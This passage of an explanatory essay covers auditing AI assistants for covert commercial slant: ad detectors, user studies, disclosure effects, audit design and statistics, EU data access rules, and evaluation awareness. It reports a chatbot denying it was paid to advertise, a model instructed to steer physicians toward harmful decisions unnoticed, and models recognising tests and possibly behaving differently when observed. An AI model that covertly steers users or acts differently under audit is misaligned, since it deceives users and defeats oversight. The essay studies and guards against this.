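|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels tokens | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labels tokens | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, checks pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, checks pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, counts words | 91.4% | 43.0% |

Performance fell most with the change of style for the simplest methods, which would suit an ad blocker on an ordinary phone, and hardly fell at all for the best detector. That detector's precision on the original ads implies about ten false alarms among 4,316 answers without ads, or 0.2%. At that rate, about 80% of its flags would be right even if only 1% of answers contained an ad.

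These scores may somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. One system wrote the original answer and a different model added the ad, so a detector can learn to recognise signs of the insertion. An assistant that wrote both together might leave fewer signs. Detectors also perform worse on unfamiliar data. In the 2025 round of Touché, a yearly research competition, most entrants trained their detectors on an older set of ads, and the best entry scored 0.77 on a newer set.

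The 2026 round also asked entrants to locate the ad and remove it. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* gives the example of someone who asks for a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker. The answer lists three machines, then promotes a tea company's bottle in three sentences. Deleting those sentences restores the original answer.

A slanted answer about laptops has no such sentences. The Alder belongs in the answer because the student asked about it, and if the assistant has left out the Birch's battery life, there is nothing to highlight or delete. Even real ads are harder to find when they fit the question closely. In 2025, the Touché organisers' own detector missed some ads for products that nearly matched the query, such as a PlayStation 4 console in an answer about playing PS4 games online.

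Labelling training data is a further obstacle. Researchers can label an inserted ad because they know where they put it. To label a tilt, they would need to know what the assistant would have written without the sponsor, which a single answer doesn't show. Heineking and colleagues also describe proposals in which advertisers bid to change the probabilities of each next token. An answer written that way could lean towards the highest bidder throughout. The team expected detectors that label tokens to work better on such answers, but tested them only on inserted ads.

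### What people notice

In the study by Tang and colleagues, 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour, believing that the researchers were studying its personality. They asked it for things like meal plans and cover letters. A computer randomly gave each person a chatbot without ads, one with ads in its replies, or one that also showed a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an ad. Half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-3.5.

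In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. That was a sensible guess, since a chatbot without ads might have named them too. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it as more helpful and credible than people who used it without ads. These comparisons are rough because each group had only about 30 people.

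Some participants simply asked. One reported asking the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. (In the book-shopping experiments, only 399 of 2,012 participants reported any bias, as Salvi and colleagues found, though some of them had used versions that weren't trying to persuade anyone.)

Expert knowledge may not help much in spotting slant. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 225 physicians made decisions about cases in their own field with the help of an AI assistant. Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing how the conditions differed. The researchers told the model to steer towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful ones in the other. The rate of harmful decisions was 2% in the first condition and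 49% in the second.

With the harmful version, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about the assistant. Some of the 141 may have had doubts they didn't report, but they still made harmful decisions. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

The experiment involved no sponsor, and steering doctors towards harm is much worse than commercial slant. A slanted assistant usually recommends an acceptable product and says nothing false, so its users have even less to notice. The physicians also had a correct answer to compare the advice with, which the student choosing a laptop may not have.

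### Does disclosure correct for slant?

If people can't spot slant themselves, the obvious remedy is to tell them who is paying. Medicine has tried this for decades. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how doctors respond. In the study, 269 internists read abstracts about three made-up drugs (NEJM, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, 2012). The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and what the abstract disclosed about funding.

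The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and they were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. When industry funded a trial, they were less willing to prescribe the drug and rated the same methods as less rigorous. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to NEJM Clinician. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down industry-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were strong or weak.

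This worried the researchers. Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, rather than its funding disclosure, should be a main factor in its credibility. The worry seems only half right. Since risk-of-bias checklists miss the sponsorship effect, a sensible reader might discount a rigorous company trial as much as a sloppy one. It is harder to decide how large the discount should be, because the effect seems much larger for antidepressants than for statins.

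Doctors may not discount sponsored trials much in practice. The internists knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they judged a trial of a fictitious drug. The psychiatrists were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues likewise found no large effect of disclosure among general practitioners.

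In the little evidence available on AI answers, the response to ad labels looks more like a general loss of trust than a correction. In the 179-person study, people who used GPT-4o with labelled ads gave it lower scores across the whole questionnaire, including for helpfulness and relevance, than people who saw unlabelled ads. The model had the same instructions in both groups, so its answers should have been equally relevant. *Ads that Talk Back*, the published version of the study, reports that only 51.7% of the people shown a label noticed it.

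Correcting for slant and losing trust in the assistant can lead the student to buy different laptops. Suppose a fair answer would lead her to rate the Alder 6 out of 10 and the Birch 7, but the slanted answer leads her to rate them 8 and 6. If a label makes her take one point off everything the assistant praises, she ends up with 7 and 5 and still buys the Alder. If she takes three points off the sponsored laptop alone, she gets 5 and 6 and buys the Birch. But if the answer had been fair, taking off three points would make her underrate the Alder, and she can't tell from the label which kind of answer she has.

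A more useful disclosure would state how much the sponsorship changes the recommendations, for example, "We recommend the Alder 65% of the time when its maker pays and 40% when nobody does." Getting those two figures requires asking the question many times under both conditions.

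## Planning and running an audit

The student's laptop question shows how each test works, but a shop's assistant answers thousands of different questions, so an audit has to estimate how much sponsorship changes its answers overall. Suppose an electronics shop lists its partner brands in its assistant's system prompt and lets an outside auditor run the assistant with and without that list. The auditor can then do a sponsor swap on the assistant that customers use.

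### Collecting the questions

She should use questions that real shoppers have asked, because any she wrote herself would likely be longer and tidier. The shop's logs would be the best source. Without them, she can copy the method of *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), which searched two public collections of chatbot conversations. A small language model flagged 3,432 messages that seemed to ask what to buy. Three people then read 2,839 of these and confirmed 2,528 as requests for commercial advice.

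The team kept 117 fairly general questions about physical products for its own audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. The median question has eight words, and the team submitted each one with its original spelling. The questions are realistic, but they are not a representative sample of what customers ask, because people in these collections are more interested in technology than most shoppers.

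An audit of a pharmacy's health assistant would follow the same steps. Clinicians would write the list of material facts, and the cheapest adequate product would often be a generic drug.

### Writing the plan first

For each question, a computer randomly picks one of the two leading brands to be the partner whenever the partnership is switched on. The main measure is how often the assistant recommends this brand with and without the partnership. The auditor also chooses four secondary measures: whether the cheapest adequate product appears, the tilt in material facts, how far verdicts go beyond the stated facts, and how many extra words the brand gets.

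She registers all this publicly before collecting any answers, as researchers do for drug trials. The plan also has to cover awkward cases, such as answers that name no product. She should count these as not recommending the brand. If she dropped them, and the partnership made the assistant more likely to name products, she would be comparing different sets of questions in the two conditions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two useful checks from an earlier method by Kaplan. In a null test, the auditor compares two batches of answers, both from the assistant without a partner. If she finds a difference, something is wrong with her procedure. In a positive control, she tells the assistant to push one brand hard, and her measures should detect this.

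She then sends each question with and without the partnership at almost the same moment, so any update to the assistant affects both conditions about equally. Later she repeats the whole set in a new random order.

Before anyone scores the answers, software removes "partner" labels and any sentence that discloses the partnership, so that raters can't tell which condition an answer came from. It records the disclosures separately. If a judge model does most of the scoring, the auditor has to check it against people on every measure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did this using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their judge's agreement with people was 0.88 for listing the recommended products but only 0.08 for recognising an unranked list, so they left that measure out of their results and said so. The judge was an OpenAI model, and some of the answers came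 from ChatGPT. For an audit of slant, a judge from a company with no stake in the result would be better.

### How many answers she needs

Suppose the assistant recommends the chosen brand 35% of the time without the partnership, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 40%. If every answer were independent, the number needed in each condition would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

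Here p₁ is 0.35 and p₂ is 0.40. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives her 80% power to detect the rise. The result is 1,468, or about 1,470, answers per condition.

But she plans to ask each question ten times, and answers to the same question resemble each other. An assistant may recommend one brand's headphones nearly every time and its printers almost never. The correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if the question makes no difference to the answer, and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. With m answers per question, the requirement grows by a factor called the design effect:

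1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about 8,070 answers per condition, because ten answers to one question provide less information than two answers to different questions.

She can recover most of this loss by asking the same questions in both conditions. The headphones question then favours the brand with and without the partnership, so that part of the variation cancels out. Medical researchers use the same design when each hospital gives one treatment for a period and then switches to the other. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the design effect, which in the auditor's terms is

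1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × η

The new term η is the correlation between two answers to the same question, one given with the partnership and one without. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) explains that η lies between 0 and ρ. If η equals ρ, the design recovers all the precision lost by asking each question repeatedly. If the partnership changes the answers to some questions much more than others, η is lower than ρ.

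With η at 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5, so she needs about 2,200 answers per condition. She can get them by asking the same 220 questions in each condition, whereas asking different questions in each would take about 1,600 questions in total. The table shows the effect of changing the number of repeats.

| Answers per question in each condition | Questions needed | Answers per condition |
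|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 880 |
| 3 | 390 | 1,170 |
| 10 | 220 | 2,200 |
| 30 | 170 | 5,140 |

Real questions are usually harder to get than answers, so asking each question ten times is a sensible compromise. More repeats would only slightly reduce the number of questions she needs. With only the 117 questions from the published audit, ten repeats would let her detect a rise of about seven points.

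Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this design can help on a programming test with 164 questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With pairing and averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points is typically enough. Wang compared different models and expects larger gains when the two are more alike, as they are when only the partnership changes.

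The analysis also has to allow for correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test tripled once he accounted for many questions sharing a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. A simple remedy is to resample whole questions. The auditor draws 220 questions at random from her 220, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each, and recalculates the change. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

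### Reporting every measure

These are invented results for 220 questions with ten answers each per condition.

| Measure | No partnership | Partnership | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the chosen brand (main measure) | 35% | 41% | +6 points | 0.001 |
| Cheapest adequate product appears | 72% | 67% | −5 points | 0.003 |
| Verdicts go beyond the stated facts | 2 points | 6 points | +4 points | 0.012 |
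| Tilt in material facts | −4 points | −1 point | +3 points | 0.03 |
| Extra words about the brand | 5 | 11 | +6 words | 0.20 |

The interval for the main measure runs from about 2.5 to 9.5 points. The auditor tests that measure on its own at the usual 5% level because she chose it in advance. For the other four, she can use Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. She compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The first two pass. The third, for the tilt in facts, is above its threshold of 0.025, so she reports that result as uncertain.

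The questions may involve 40 brands, with only five or six questions for each. Even if partnerships had no effect, about two of the 40 would look significant at the 5% level. Holm's method would be very strict here, since the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.00125 for any brand to be flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged brands. This suits a first screening, because the auditor can then test those brands again with new questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every comparison, including any that a researcher might otherwise leave out.

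If the main measure shows no significant change, the auditor still can't report that the assistant is free of slant. She should decide beforehand what change would be too small to matter, perhaps five points. If she then finds a rise of one point, with an interval from −2.5 to 4.5, the whole interval lies within five points of zero, so she can report that any effect is probably smaller than that. An interval from −6 to 8 would mean that the audit was too small to rule out a change that matters.

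### 117 questions to ChatGPT and Google

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit shows the practical problems of studying the products consumers use, although it did not test for slant because the team could not vary sponsorship. In September 2026 they submitted each of their 117 questions three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to the two companies' APIs (the interfaces programmers use to access a model), and to Google Search. Of the 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced a response. The team could recover an AI Overview from only 134 of the 351 Google searches.

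To measure how much two answers overlapped, they divided the number of products named in both by the number named in at least one. If one answer names laptops A, B and C and the other names B, C and D, the overlap is two out of four, or 50%. They did the same for the websites the answers cited.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
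| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap in products between repeats | 17.8% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
| Overlap in websites between repeats | 26.0% | 29.8% | 45.9% |
| Overlap in websites between consumer version and API | 12.0% | 14.8% | – |

The first two rows cover only answers that named a product. The product overlaps are somewhat too low, because the team counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, someone who asks ChatGPT the same question twice will often get a mostly different list of products. ChatGPT and Gemini had no website in common 77% of the time when asked the same question.

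The answers were more stable in style than in content. ChatGPT's three answers differed in whether they stated a first-person preference for only 21% of questions. This allows a rough check on ρ, the correlation used above. If a question gets a first-person preference with probability x, three answers differ with probability 3x(1 − x), so the average of x(1 − x) is about 0.07. The total variance is 0.79 × 0.21, or 0.166, so about 42% of it lies within questions and 58% between them. That makes ρ nearly 0.6, close to the assumed 0.5. Because ρ could be quite different for recommendations of a particular brand, an auditor should run a small pilot to estimate it.

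An API is convenient for an audit because the auditor can choose the model and send thousands of requests. But the sources it cites often differ from those that consumers see. For ChatGPT, the overlap between API and website sources was only 12%, although the team sent each pair of requests a fraction of a second apart. Ordinary variation may explain part of the difference, since the website's sources overlap by only 26% from one repeat to the next, but 12% is less than half of that. ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers' sites such as Nvidia's more often, while the website cited technology magazines more often. An auditor who used only the API could therefore overestimate how much consumers' answers rely on manufacturers' pages.

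The team compared the sources the two versions cited, not the products they recommended, so the recommendations could be more alike than the sources. The two versions may also use different models. The team asked the logged-out ChatGPT website which model it used, and the answer matched the model they used through the API, but they could not verify this.

### Records that outsiders can't see

The electronics shop cooperated with its auditor, but an auditor of ChatGPT or Gemini usually has only the answers. The company's logs would show what people actually ask and how often a commercial message was in the context. The system prompt would show any instruction to favour a brand, and advertising contracts would show which brands to test. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found no publicly documented product with an open auction for sponsored text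 inside answers, but a private deal wouldn't appear in public documentation.

Even the list of sources in an answer is incomplete. ChatGPT's API returned an average of 37 pages per request from its web searches and cited about three of them in the answer. A paid article could be among the other 34, and a user of the website would not see it listed.

Medical researchers have had better records, though often late. They learned how one company had handled its gabapentin trials only because lawsuits made its internal documents public. Since 2014 the US government has also published drug companies' payments to doctors in a register called Open Payments, which lets researchers look for conflicts of interest beyond a study's funding. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* reports that cancer meta-analyses were more likely to favour a treatment when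 its maker had sponsored the study or paid the authors. No comparable register lists the companies that pay to influence AI answers.

The European Union is about to open some of these records. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the first such decision for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has to comply with the extra duties by January 2027.

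The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the two kinds of data access that Article 40 of the act gives researchers. Paragraph 12 lets them get data that is already public on the service, if they are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Paragraph 4 lets researchers at a research institution apply for internal data through a national regulator, which has 80 working days to pass on the request or explain why it won't. The project has to concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. These risks include harm to consumer protection and to public health, so an audit of commercial slant should qualify.

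Google's search engine already falls under these rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is using paragraph 4 to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. They say the designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, but how much of ordinary chat it covers is less certain. A laptop recommendation that the model writes without searching could therefore be harder to investigate.

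OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads. The act requires companies to disclose how an ad targets groups of people. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out that OpenAI might avoid disclosing the descriptions its advertisers supply, called "context hints", by arguing that they concern conversations rather than people.

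Companies don't always comply, either. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data. The rules also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the electronics shop could refuse an auditor.

An auditor without special access could still put the same question to ChatGPT's free version many times and compare answers shown with an ad for the Alder to answers shown without one. This comparison is less confounded than one between free and paid accounts. But OpenAI decides when an ad appears, so the comparison isn't randomised, and something in the conversation could affect both whether the ad appears and what the answer says.

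### Who pays the auditor

Medical research gives good reason to care who funds the audit. In *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche (2006) found 24 pairs of reviews that compared the same two drugs for the same disease and appeared within two years of each other. One review in each pair came from Cochrane, which aims to avoid conflicts of interest. In eight of the pairs, a drug company had supported the other review.

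Of those eight company-supported reviews, the seven that reached a conclusion about the drug all recommended it without reservations. None of the Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated effects of the drugs were similar on average. Seven of the eight Cochrane reviews treated the new drug's higher price as a problem, but none of the company-supported ones did. In one pair, both reviews noted signs that unfavourable trials of a schizophrenia drug might be missing. The Cochrane review advised readers to be cautious, while the other review dismissed the problem because the manufacturer had said there were no more trials.

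Jørgensen and colleagues worked at a Cochrane centre and knew which reviews were Cochrane's when they judged them. Their sample of eight pairs was also small. They published the details of every pair so that readers could check their judgements, which is a good example for an auditor to follow.

A company-funded audit of an assistant could go wrong in the same way. The auditor might measure a six-point rise correctly and then call the influence of partnerships "limited". An auditor paid by a rival might call the same rise "alarming". An auditor can make slanted wording harder by writing the possible conclusions into her plan, for instance that a rise whose whole interval lies above two points means "partnerships change recommendations".

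Company money often brings better access to data. In one pair of reviews that Jørgensen compared, the company-supported review had data on individual patients, while the Cochrane reviewers asked for more data and got none. An AI company would probably also rather show its system prompts to an auditor it pays. The DSA requires annual independent audits, but Olaizola Rosenblat notes that the companies choose the auditors. Vetted researchers can check those audits if they can get the same records without taking the company's money.

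Whoever pays for the audit, the auditor should publish the answers and her code with the report. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for the hospital version of her design, calls for both, as well as the registration number, the full plan, and the funder's role.

### When a model recognises a test

An assistant may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it, and models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from both settings. Shown one of each kind, the best of nine leading models would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, and 95% when the transcripts showed a model using tools to carry out tasks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. It also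 mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates depending on whether they seemed to be observed. Another cited study found that models behaved much the same whether or not they voiced suspicion. These results may not carry over to shopping advice. The research is mostly about safety tests, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that different benchmarks may measure different kinds of recognition.

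If the prompts look like a test, a model will probably favour the sponsor less, so the audit would underestimate the slant. A clear rise in sponsored recommendations is still good evidence of slant, but a result near zero is less reassuring.

The auditor can't rely on asking the model whether it noticed the test or on searching its answers for signs of suspicion. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models without visible reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time, even though they may have recognised it. It is better to avoid cues that a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists two: rigid formatting, such as multiple-choice questions, and material that the model remembers from known benchmarks. For example, "whats a good laptop for uni under 900" looks much less like a test than a prompt with ten neatly listed facts about two laptops.

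The auditor could ask some questions in both the shoppers' own wording and a tidied version, then compare the slant. If the slant is six points with the shoppers' wording and one point with the tidied version, she should trust the first figure more. She would need a large sample, because a difference between two slants is harder to measure than either slant alone.

Developers may have trained models on real questions from public collections, so new questions from shoppers would be safer. Each conversation is new to the model, but the company could recognise an auditor whose account has asked about headphones 20 times. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser profile for each chatbot request and sent their requests through home internet connections across the Netherlands. An auditor could also recruit shoppers to ask their own questions from their own accounts. She would have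 less control over the conditions, but neither the model nor the company could easily distinguish her volunteers from other customers.
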